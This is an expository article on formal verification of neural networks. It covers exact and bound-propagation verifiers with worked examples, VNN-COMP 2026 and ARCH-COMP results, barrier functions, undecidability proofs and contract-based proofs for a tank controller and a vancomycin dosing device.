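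In VNN-LIB, the query language used at VNN-COMP, a query describes what a counterexample would look like. A tool proves the requirement by showing that no input fits the description. For the max network and a tolerance of 0.1, a counterexample is a pair of readings from 0 to 10 whose output y satisfies one of these conditions:

- y > x1 + 0.1 and y > x2 + 0.1, so the output is too high
- y < x1 − 0.1 or y < x2 − 0.1, so the output is too low

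The first version of VNN-LIB couldn't compare outputs with inputs like this, so the designers of one competition task added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can also describe queries about several networks, such as whether two networks agree.

### Two cases for each neuron

To answer a query exactly, a verifier can translate the network into linear arithmetic. With z for a neuron's weighted sum and h for its output after ReLU, Bollig gives this formula:

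z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ and ((z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z))

The formulas for all the neurons, joined by "and", describe the whole network. Adding the description of a counterexample gives a formula that has a solution exactly when a counterexample exists. Bollig's decidability result holds because an algorithm can decide whether any formula of this kind has a solution.

The difficulty comes from the "or". Once we fix which case applies to each neuron, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Linear programming*, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, then quickly finds each output's largest and smallest values. The simplest exact method solves one linear problem for each combination of cases.

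### Where the max network fails

The second max network has three ReLUs and therefore eight combinations. For readings from 0 to 10, h1 is never off, because both of its weights are positive. h3 is on when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 is on when x2 is more than about 0.0885 times x1. The only point where h2 and h3 are both off is (0, 0). This leaves three regions:

| Region | ReLUs on | Error, N − max | Range of the error |
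|---|---|---|---|
| x2 ≥ x1 | h1, h2 | 0.07 − 0.0048·x1 − 0.0028·x2 | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x2 between 0.0885·x1 and x1 | h1, h2, h3 | 0.07 − 0.0057·x1 − 0.0019·x2 | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x2 ≤ 0.0885·x1 | h1, h3 | 0.07 + 0.0783·x1 − 0.9511·x2 | 0.011 to 0.853 |

Since the error is linear in each region, its extremes lie at the regions' corners. The error is lowest at (10, 10), where the network returns 9.994, and highest at (10, 0), where the network returns 10.853. The specification "within 0.1 of the maximum" therefore fails, although it holds at the inputs (3, 2) and (4, 9), where N(3, 2) = 3.049 and N(4, 9) = 9.026. The smallest ε for which the specification holds is 0.853.

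The formulas also explain the failure. In the first two regions, h1 adds 0.0792·x1 to the output and h2 subtracts 0.084·x1, so the two nearly cancel. When x2 is close to zero, h2 switches off and no longer offsets h1. In the tank, this could happen if the second sensor failed and read zero while the first read 10.

Random testing would probably have found this error too. The pairs that violate the tolerance of 0.1 form a thin triangle covering about 4% of the square, so a hundred random tests would almost certainly include one. But the exact method also shows where the specification holds. If both readings are at least 0.9, the third region cannot be reached and the error is never more than 0.07. An engineer could write this guarantee into a contract for the network and have ordinary code reject readings below 0.9.

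### The price of exactness

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Most are impossible, as are five of the eight in the max network, but a verifier still has to determine which ones.

Bollig shows that deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. If someone supplies the right combination of cases, a computer can check it quickly, but no known method finds such a combination quickly for every network. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take the condition "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can test it:

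1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and otherwise 1. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the proof needs a second device:

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

This is zero only if x is 0 or 1. The network contains one device of the first kind for every condition in the puzzle and one of the second kind for every variable, so it has an input with the required outputs exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Without ReLUs, the problem reduces to linear programming, which can be solved quickly.

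The result concerns the worst case, and practical problems may be much easier. SAT is also NP-complete, yet bounded model checking gets useful answers from SAT solvers. With some other activation functions, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists at all. Bollig describes a result for networks that can also use the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. Deciding every question about these networks is equivalent to an open problem about arithmetic with exponentials that Alfred Tarski raised.

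In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks, and used it on ten requirements for ACAS Xu. Some queries took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. The requirements are still part of VNN-COMP. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, three tools answered all 186.

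### Bounds for many cases at once

Part of this improvement comes from faster hardware, and part from methods that avoid examining most of the cases. *Bound propagation* carries a range of possible values from layer to layer. Suppose the max network must never return more than 11 for readings from 0 to 10. This is true, since its largest output is 10.853. The simplest way to look for a proof is to compute an interval for each neuron:

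| Neuron | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 to 5.3 | 0 to 5.3 |
| h2 | −1 to 11.3 | 0 to 11.3 |
| h3 | −10.3 to 10.3 | 0 to 10.3 |

Putting the three upper limits into the last layer gives

0.24 × 5.3 + 0.84 × 11.3 + 0.97 × 10.3 + 0.07 = 20.825.

So the output is at most 20.825, which is correct but too weak to prove the limit of 11. The intervals treat the neurons as independent, but h2 is largest when x2 is 10 and h3 is largest when x2 is 0. The failure is a false alarm, like the one from the coarse abstraction of the tank.

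*Linear bounds* keep some of the connection. The neuron h1 is *stable*, because its sum never becomes negative and its ReLU therefore never changes anything. h2 and h3 are *unstable*, since their sums can have either sign. For an unstable neuron whose sum z lies between l and u, the ReLU's graph stays below the straight line through its two end points:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For h3 this gives h3 ≤ 0.5·z + 5.15. Replacing each unstable neuron by its line, and each z by its formula, gives a bound in terms of the inputs:

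y ≤ 0.5016·x1 + 0.4205·x2 + 5.8372

Its largest value is about 15.06, at (10, 10). That is much better than 20.825, but still above 11.

The remaining step is *branch and bound*, which splits a case in two wherever the bounds are too loose. Here h3 has the loosest line, so the verifier considers its two cases separately:

- If h3 is off, y ≤ 0.0020·x1 + 0.9200·x2 + 0.8417, which is at most 10.06.
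- If h3 is on, y ≤ 1.0011·x1 − 0.0791·x2 + 0.8417, which is at most 10.853.

Both are below 11, so the requirement holds. The proof needed only one split and did not depend on whether h2 is on or off. For a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting only the cases it has not yet settled. The number of splits can still grow exponentially, but each split avoided eliminates a whole branch.

The most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, follows this plan on graphics processors, which can compute bounds for many cases at once. It also adjusts the lines it uses as lower bounds for unstable ReLUs. The output of a ReLU with input z is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, and the best α depends on the query, so the tool searches for good values with gradient steps, much as in training.

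Some tools split the inputs instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, may cut the input box into smaller boxes if the network is small, and split the ReLUs if it is large. Cutting works well with five inputs, but with 3,072, halving the range of each input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### When an answer is reliable

Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete. If the bounds fit within the requirement, so does every actual output, but if they are too loose to fit, the requirement may or may not hold. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that entered the competition in 2026, searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the query.

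Branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks if the tool can split every unstable ReLU and then solve the remaining linear problems exactly. The splitting must end because the network has finitely many ReLUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as both sound and complete in this sense. But the splitting may take longer than anyone can wait, and the floating-point gap remains unless the tool accounts for rounding.

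A counterexample is easy to confirm, but as with testing, failing to find one proves nothing. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the inputs, tries to push the most extreme outputs it finds further, and reports "proved" if none of them violates the requirement. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On ACAS Xu, it reported 115 proofs, and no competitor refuted any of them. On a set of 21 queries about image-generating networks, it gave two wrong answers. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method because it scales better to large networks, although it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

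### The competition in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 3,373 queries in 24 groups, which the organisers call benchmarks. A tool received 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

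| Place | Tool | Score | Queries answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
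| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner answered about 94% of the queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple found almost as many counterexamples (1,007), but only 544 proofs. This suggests that branch and bound matters most for proofs, although the comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

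Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It came second with no known wrong answers, but its 1,947 proofs are only as reliable as the code that produced them.

The column of wrong answers includes cases in which a tool claimed a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples, which would make the tool's output useless without making its proofs unsound. More importantly, the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a tool with a zero in the table may still have produced false proofs.

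Two benchmarks address this. One consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and its designer knew which puzzles have solutions. The other contains counterexamples hidden so that the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. A stronger remedy would be to have each tool write out its proof, as Isabelle can, for a small independent program to check. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

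### Results by task

The share of answered queries varies widely. These are the figures for six of the benchmarks:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Cersyve, safety of control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% | 91.7% |
| Collins RUL, remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 100% | 100% |
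| cGAN, generated pictures of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| CORA, digits and small photographs | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% | 59.5% |

A verifier can answer a query by either proving or refuting the requirement. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the 180 requirements and refuted 127. Many of the benchmark's networks lack the required robustness, so even a better verifier could not prove that they have it.

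The percentages also depend on how the designers chose the queries. For CIFAR-100, they removed pictures that a basic version of CROWN could handle. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark deliberately includes queries that α,β-CROWN had failed to answer within 1,000 seconds, and the tool answered 63.3% of that set in the competition. The winning team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including CIFAR-100. That could favour its tool, but removing the easy queries works against it.

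A test on all available pictures better shows what a user could expect. Before the competition, Challenging Certified Training ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds. One network, for small photographs, classified 83.54% of the pictures correctly. For ε = 2/255, the verifier proved robustness for 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%. Across all six networks, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries. All six had been specially trained to make such proofs easier.

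It is hard to say how much the tools have improved since 2025. α,β-CROWN won that year too, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, but the main track had only seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks. The organisers have since changed the tasks and the rules for checking counterexamples, so the totals are not comparable. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

### What makes a query hard

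The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The 18 queries about it range from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to all of them. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, have only about 70,000 parameters in two or three layers. Their designers replaced one standard operation with another to make verification easier. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 14 million times as many as these transformers.

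But the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered 95% of the cGAN queries, where some networks have tens of millions of parameters, and 84% of the CORA queries, where the largest network has 1.1 million. Each cGAN network joins an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to the car in the image. Its inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, so the verifier has only five inputs to consider, however large the generated image is.

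The size of the input set also affects how hard a network is to verify. If each reading can vary by up to 0.1 around the sample (3, 2), all three ReLUs of the max network are on for every input in the box. The network is then a single linear formula there, and the verifier has no cases to split. The error lies between 0.048 and 0.050, so the output is within 0.1 of the maximum, as required. This proof is easy because it covers so few inputs. Proofs around thousands of such points could still miss the triangle near (10, 0). A query about one pixel of VGG-16 may also be manageable because a small change can leave most of the network's ReLUs in the same state.

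The number of unstable ReLUs can change even if the function doesn't. In the max network, h1 equals its sum z for all readings from 0 to 10, and we could compute it with two ReLUs instead:

h1 = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

The network returns exactly the same outputs on these readings, but both new ReLUs are unstable, and each of the three regions now splits in two. The tool Relusplitter similarly makes existing networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of such networks alongside the originals, and its designers set a time limit three times as long for the altered versions. So even when two networks compute the same function, one can be much harder to verify than the other.

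Fixing the state of every ReLU doesn't make a transformer linear, because transformers also multiply computed values together and use exponentials. α,β-CROWN can split the ranges of these operations too, but a finite list of cases no longer guarantees an exact answer.

The competition's closest benchmark to language is safeNLP, which has 1,080 queries about sentences such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reword the sentence in various ways and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The query is whether a small network with about 4,000 parameters puts everything in that box into the right category. A proof covers any rewording whose numbers fall inside the box, but it can't show that a new rewording's numbers will fall there, because that depends on the language model, which isn't part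 of the query.

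## A network inside a loop

A controller repeats its single pass at every tick, and each output affects the next input. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, describe such a *closed loop* with two functions. The network N reads the current state x and returns a command N(x). The *plant* P, meaning whatever the network controls, then moves to the next state:

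x′ = P(x, N(x))

This is a transition system in which every state has exactly one successor. Invariants and reachability searches apply to it as they did to the hand-written program, but x may now be any real number, so a tool has to work with sets of states.

### The tank with a learned controller

Suppose the tank's controller can now raise or lower the level by any amount up to one unit per tick, and a network chooses the amount:

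N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 4) + ReLU(x − 6)  and  x′ = x + N(x)

This network is a hand-made stand-in for a trained one, small enough to check on paper. Its two ReLUs switch at levels 4 and 6, which gives three cases:

| Level x | Output N(x) | Next level x′ |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4 | 1 | x + 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 − x | 5 |
| 6 or more | −1 | x − 1 |

If the level is between 3 and 7, the next level is between 4 and 6, and every level after that is exactly 5. The tank therefore meets its requirement, 3 ≤ x ≤ 7. This requirement is inductive as it stands, which it wasn't for the hand-written controller.

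A tool that tracks only the range of each variable falsely reports a possible violation after the first step. For x from 3 to 7, ReLU(x − 4) is between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 6) is between 0 and 1. The tool therefore bounds the output between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and adding this to x gives a next level between 1 and 9. The second step gives −3 to 13. The width of the range doubles at each step, so after ten steps the computed range is −2043 to 2053.

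The calculation loses information in two places. The first is inside the network, where it treats the two ReLUs as independent, as the interval calculation for the max network did. The network could output 2 only if the first ReLU were 0 and the second were 1, but the first is 0 only below level 4 and the second is 1 only at level 7. The actual outputs are between −1 and 1.

The other loss occurs when the tool adds N(x) to x. Even if the output range of −1 to 1 is exact, adding it to levels of 3 to 7 gives 2 to 8, and the next step gives 1 to 9. The upper bound of 8 comes from raising a level of 7 by 1, although the network always lowers the level at 7. So a verifier that computes the network's output range exactly can still raise a false alarm about the loop if it doesn't track which outputs go with which states.

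Splitting the range at 4 and 6 removes both losses. Within each piece, the network is a single formula, so the tool can simplify x + N(x) before substituting numbers. In the middle piece, x + (5 − x) is 5. The three pieces give 4 to 5, 5, and 5 to 6, which together make up the true range of 4 to 6. But if every piece split into three again at every step, ten steps would produce 59,049 pieces, and a controller with hundreds of ReLUs has far more places where the range can be split.

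### Keeping x and N(x) together

Linear bounds, as used on the max network, are cheaper than splitting and keep the output tied to x. For levels from 3 to 7, ReLU(x − 4) lies between 0.75(x − 4) and 0.75(x − 4) + 0.75. Similarly, ReLU(x − 6) lies between 0.25(x − 6) and 0.25(x − 6) + 0.75. Putting these bands into the formula for the next level gives

0.5x + 1.75 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x + 3.25.

The next level is therefore between 3.25 and 6.75, and no split was necessary. This range is wider than the true one, but it lies inside the range we started from, so the tank is always safe. If the tool continues, with new bands for each range, it gets 3.66 to 6.34, then 4.36 to 5.64, and then exactly 5.

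*Zonotopes* extend this idea to systems with many variables. A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of some unknowns, each between −1 and 1, which the variables can share. The starting levels are 5 + 2e. The network's output contains −e, with the same e, so the sum contains only a single e:

x′ = 5 + e + 0.375e₂ + 0.375e₃

The new unknowns e₂ and e₃ stand for positions within the two bands. Each step can add more unknowns, and a tool that merges some to save time loses part of the connection again.

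The tank's plant is a simple addition, but a pendulum's motion involves a sine, and a straight-line formula may be too crude for that. A *Taylor model* uses a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. For example, for angles a up to 0.5 radians, sin a is within 0.0003 of a − a³/6. A tool can do exact algebra with the polynomial and treat only the error as an interval.

### Twelve control problems

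ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verifying continuous systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. The organisers don't rank the tools. CORA represents sets with a curved kind of zonotope, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the bounds from α,β-CROWN. immrax uses intervals and sets with flat sides, and attempted only five problems.

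In most of the problems, the network reads the state at regular intervals and the plant follows the same command until the next reading. The table gives the number of these readings within the time limit.

| Problem | Numbers in the state | Time limit | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 | proved for all three controllers |
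| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | proved |
| Aircraft climb advice | 3, plus the last advice | 10 s | 10 | depends on the starting climb rate |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 | one controller proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | open |
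| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | 30 | proved for both controllers |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | proved only from a smaller start set |

None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, whereas VNN-COMP includes networks with millions of parameters. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant may cause some of the remaining difficulties. The pole on a cart has by far the most readings, and most tools failed on it. CORA proved the requirement only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its length, which left less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

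The docking requirement limits a spacecraft's speed according to its distance from another craft. The controller appears to work in simulations, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof only when it halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the form of the requirement, which involves square roots and is the only nonlinear one in the competition.

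Splitting the starting states into smaller sets made several proofs possible but increased the running time. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor requirement only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

The controller itself also affects verification time. Two navigation networks have the same layout, but the designers trained one on sets of states and the other on single points. CORA verified the first in 2.3 seconds and the second in 412 seconds.

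The aircraft results need qualification because the tools didn't check every choice the pilot can make. The pilot may choose among up to three accelerations at each step. CORA and CROWN-Reach considered only two pilots, one who always picks the middle acceleration and one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach considered only the first. A proof for either pilot doesn't cover one who switches between accelerations. When the aircraft starts at a climb rate of −22.5, the pilot who always picks the middle acceleration avoids the danger zone, but the other doesn't.

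immrax also assumed a network that reacts continuously, without fixed readings. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement, but immrax found a violation. Both verdicts can be correct, because a different reading interval makes a different transition system. (immrax's result for attitude control is unclear, since the report's table lists a violation and its text describes a proof.)

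The organisers reused the 2025 problems, so the two years' results can be compared. The set of proved, refuted and open cases barely changed, but JuliaReach became much faster. One of its proofs about the double pendulum took 14 minutes, down from 40.

### A proof without a time limit

A proof about the first five seconds doesn't cover the sixth. An inductive invariant has no such limit, and control engineers often write one as a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to every state. It has to satisfy three conditions:

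1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every start state.
2. B(x) > 0 in every bad state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 after one step.

The first and third conditions make B(x) ≤ 0 an inductive invariant, and the second means that it excludes every bad state.

For the tank, B(x) = |x − 5| − 2 works. It is at most 0 exactly when x is between 3 and 7, so the first two conditions hold. For the third, levels from 3 to 4 rise by one unit, levels from 6 to 7 fall by one unit, and levels in between go straight to 5. The next level is therefore at most 1 away from 5, which makes B(x′) at most −1. A disturbance could shift that level by up to one unit without breaking the invariant.

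*Lyapunov functions* are used to prove stability, as barrier functions are for safety. A Lyapunov function measures how far the system is from its goal, and every step has to reduce it. On the tank, V(x) = |x − 5| falls by 1 in each step until the level is within 1 of the goal, and the next step takes it to 5. This is Floyd's argument for termination, except that his uses whole numbers, which can't keep falling forever without going below zero. A real number can keep falling through 1, ½, ¼ and so on, so a proof that the tank reaches its goal needs a minimum drop per step. Without one, the function may show only that the level gets closer.

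Guessing B was easy for one water level, but few people could do it for the quadrotor's 12 numbers. Researchers therefore also train networks to serve as B or V. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) includes these among the *certificate functions* that people now learn. Training can adjust the weights to reduce violations of the three conditions at sampled states. The conditions may still fail between the samples, so a verifier has to check the finished function.

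For the tank, the verifier looks for a level x with B(x) ≤ 0 and B(x + N(x)) > 0. This covers a single step, so the check doesn't involve a loop. Since |x − 5| equals ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(5 − x), it is an ordinary query about six ReLUs, two in the controller and two for each use of B. The query must cover the whole region where B(x) ≤ 0, which may be much larger than the small start sets in ARCH-COMP. Some queries about control systems are small enough for current tools, as the Cersyve results at VNN-COMP showed.

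In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object that the central part of such a safety argument is itself an unverified network. This is a good objection to a certificate that has been trained but not verified. Once a sound verifier has confirmed the three conditions, though, it no longer matters how B was produced, just as it didn't matter that a language model had suggested an invariant. An engineer still can't learn why the system is safe by reading a trained B.

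### Loops that no algorithm can settle

If the plant is piecewise linear, an algorithm can always answer the question for a fixed number of steps. Ten copies of the tank's network and its addition, chained together, form one larger ReLU network, and Bollig's result shows that queries about a single pass through such a network are decidable.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can decide whether a loop ever reaches a bad state if the number of steps is unlimited. This holds even if the plant only stores the network's output as the next state.

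The proof turns programs into networks. A *two-counter machine* is a simple computer with numbered instructions and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another instruction if a counter is zero. The last instruction is STOP. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually stops.

The network's three inputs are the current line p and the counters c₀ and c₁, and its three outputs are their next values. It needs to know which instruction to carry out, and ReLUs can test for this. For line 4, one way is

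a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − 4) − ReLU(4 − p)),

which is 1 if p is 4 and 0 for every other whole number. If line 4 adds 1 to the first counter, the network computes c₀ + a. If line 4 jumps to line 9 when that counter is zero, the next line is

p′ = p + a + 4·ReLU(a − c₀).

On line 4 with c₀ = 0, this gives 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. With a larger c₀ it gives 5, so the machine moves to the next line as usual. Schilling and Zimmermann's network has six hidden layers and contains a block of neurons for each instruction. Each pass through the loop carries out one step of the machine, so an algorithm that could tell whether the loop reaches the STOP line could also tell whether the machine stops.

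Bollig proves a related result about *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence of symbols and update a list of internal numbers after each one. Here too, no algorithm can decide whether a network rejects every possible sequence, a problem called *emptiness*.

His proof starts from a puzzle known as Post's correspondence problem. Each symbol stands for two strings of digits, and the task is to find a sequence of symbols whose first strings, joined in order, spell the same text as their second strings. Suppose a stands for 10 and 101, and b stands for 11 and 1. The sequence ab gives 10·11 from the first strings and 101·1 from the second, and both spell 1011. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution.

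A single number can store a text of any length. Start with r = 0, and for each digit d replace r by r/2 + d/2. The text 1011 gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and finally 0.8125. Since each symbol's string in the puzzle starts with a 1, different texts never give the same number. Bollig treats these numbers as probabilities in a machine that moves between its states at random. He combines two such machines, one for each version, into a third that accepts with probability

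½(r₁ + 1 − r₂),

which is exactly ½ when the two texts agree. After ab it is ½, and after a alone it is 0.3125. A recurrent network can reproduce these calculations because each symbol updates the probabilities with sums and multiplications, and a layer does the same. So an algorithm for recurrent networks would also solve the puzzles.

For plants with suitable descriptions, including the linear rules of some cruise controls, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a tool can still search for violations by checking one step, then two, then three, and so on. The search will eventually find a violation if there is one, but it never ends if the loop is safe.

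Some safe loops therefore have no barrier function B that is a ReLU network with rational weights. If every safe loop had one, a tool could alternate between checking longer runs and trying the next candidate for B. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the tool could decide whether any given loop is safe, which is impossible.

These theorems need numbers of unlimited size or precision. With three 32-bit numbers, the two-counter machine has at most 2⁹⁶ states, which is finite but far too many to search.

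### Adding the surrounding software

Most controllers are part of larger programs, and some projects aim to use established proof methods for everything except the network. RoboChart, a modelling language for robot software, describes components as processes that communicate through shared events, much as the first tank and its controller shared the action fill(3). Its underlying notation is CSP, a *process algebra*, and an extension treats a trained network as another process, which receives inputs and then offers outputs. Engineers can then check whether the network refines the component it replaces, though they usually have to allow some tolerance. If a trained tank controller returned 0.98 where the old one returned 1, exact refinement would fail even though the difference is harmless.

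Daggitt and colleagues instead extend their method for the car in a cross-wind, which leaves a contract about the network to a solver. The proof about the rest of the system holds for *any* function that satisfies the contract. For the tank, the contract would be:

if 3 ≤ x ≤ 7, then 3 ≤ x + N(x) ≤ 7

Safety at all later times then follows by induction, whatever the weights are. If someone retrains the network, only the solver has to run again.

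Their tool Vehicle originally exported such contracts only to Agda. It now also supports Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and the commercial prover Imandra. The researchers proved the car's safety in all four provers. Connecting a prover to Vehicle took 775 lines of code on average.

The second example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network has five inputs (the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The drug's concentration must never exceed a safe limit. After each dose it rises to a peak and then decays, following an exponential formula, so the proof must cover continuous change as well as discrete decisions.

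The network's contract requires the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to stay within the limit. The proof goes through the doses one by one. Doses are far enough apart that the drug already in the body is past its peak when the next dose is given, so its concentration only falls. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so by the contract the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. The Rocq proof took about 1,200 lines, mostly for the algebra and calculus of the exponential curves. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first safety proof in a general-purpose proof assistant for a continuous system with a neural controller and no time limit.

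The proof covers only overdoses, so a network that gave hardly any of the drug would satisfy the same contract. The researchers trained their network on the specification to show that some network can meet it. Their model of the body treats it as a single volume of blood.

The connection between the two halves also depends on an axiom that Rocq accepts without proof. The solver, Marabou, reported that the network satisfies its contract, and Vehicle wrote this result into the Rocq file as the axiom. If the result was wrong, or if rounding makes the running network behave differently from the one Marabou analysed, Rocq would still accept the theorem. Some solvers can now produce proofs of their results, and Daggitt and colleagues want proof assistants to check them.

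## Requirements and environments for learned components

The contracts for the learned tank controller and the vancomycin device refer to water levels and drug concentrations, which are numbers with an agreed meaning. Many learned components receive camera images instead. People usually train a network for an image task because they can't write the rule by hand, but a proof needs that rule as its Φ.

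### A formula for "pedestrian"

An exact requirement for the pedestrian detector in the braking system SMIRK would be a formula about pixel values that is true of every picture with a pedestrian and false of all others. It would have to include people with umbrellas and people half hidden behind a van, but exclude a person on a poster. If anyone had such a formula, a programmer could run it on the camera's pictures instead of using the network.

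Requirements for ordinary software are rarely this hard to write, because they can be much simpler than the program. A fast sorting program may be hard to follow, but it is only required to output the same items as the input, in increasing order. Nobody knows a similarly short requirement for perception. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for any task that imitates human perception.

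Developers have a set of labelled examples instead of a specification. A specification gives the right answer for every input, but a thousand labelled pictures give it for only a thousand inputs. A program that stores those pictures with their labels and answers "no" to everything else agrees with all the data. Fresh test pictures would expose this program, but a larger table that included them would pass the same test. If two networks agree on every labelled picture but disagree on a new one, developers can't tell from the data which is right.

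Some useful requirements compare a network's answers with each other without specifying the right answer. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans. If it approves one applicant, it should also approve anyone with a higher income who is otherwise the same. This requirement can be written as a formula over all inputs because income is one of the input variables. A similar requirement for pictures, that the network should still recognize a car after it moves slightly to the left, is much harder to write because no single input variable represents the car's position.

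*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls such specifications an open challenge. It proposes building them from statements about *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its input. In one example, a robot's gripper, once it holds an object, must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. The temporal part of this requirement is exact, but whether the gripper "holds an object" depends on the embedding, so the requirement can be wrong wherever the embedding is.

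### Robust and wrong

Local robustness requires a network to give the same output for every image within a distance ε of a given image. It can be specified without defining a pedestrian, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is correct. A network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is locally robust at any image and for any ε. If a more useful network misclassifies a man in a dark coat as a shadow, and does the same for every image within ε, a verifier will correctly report that the network is robust at that image.

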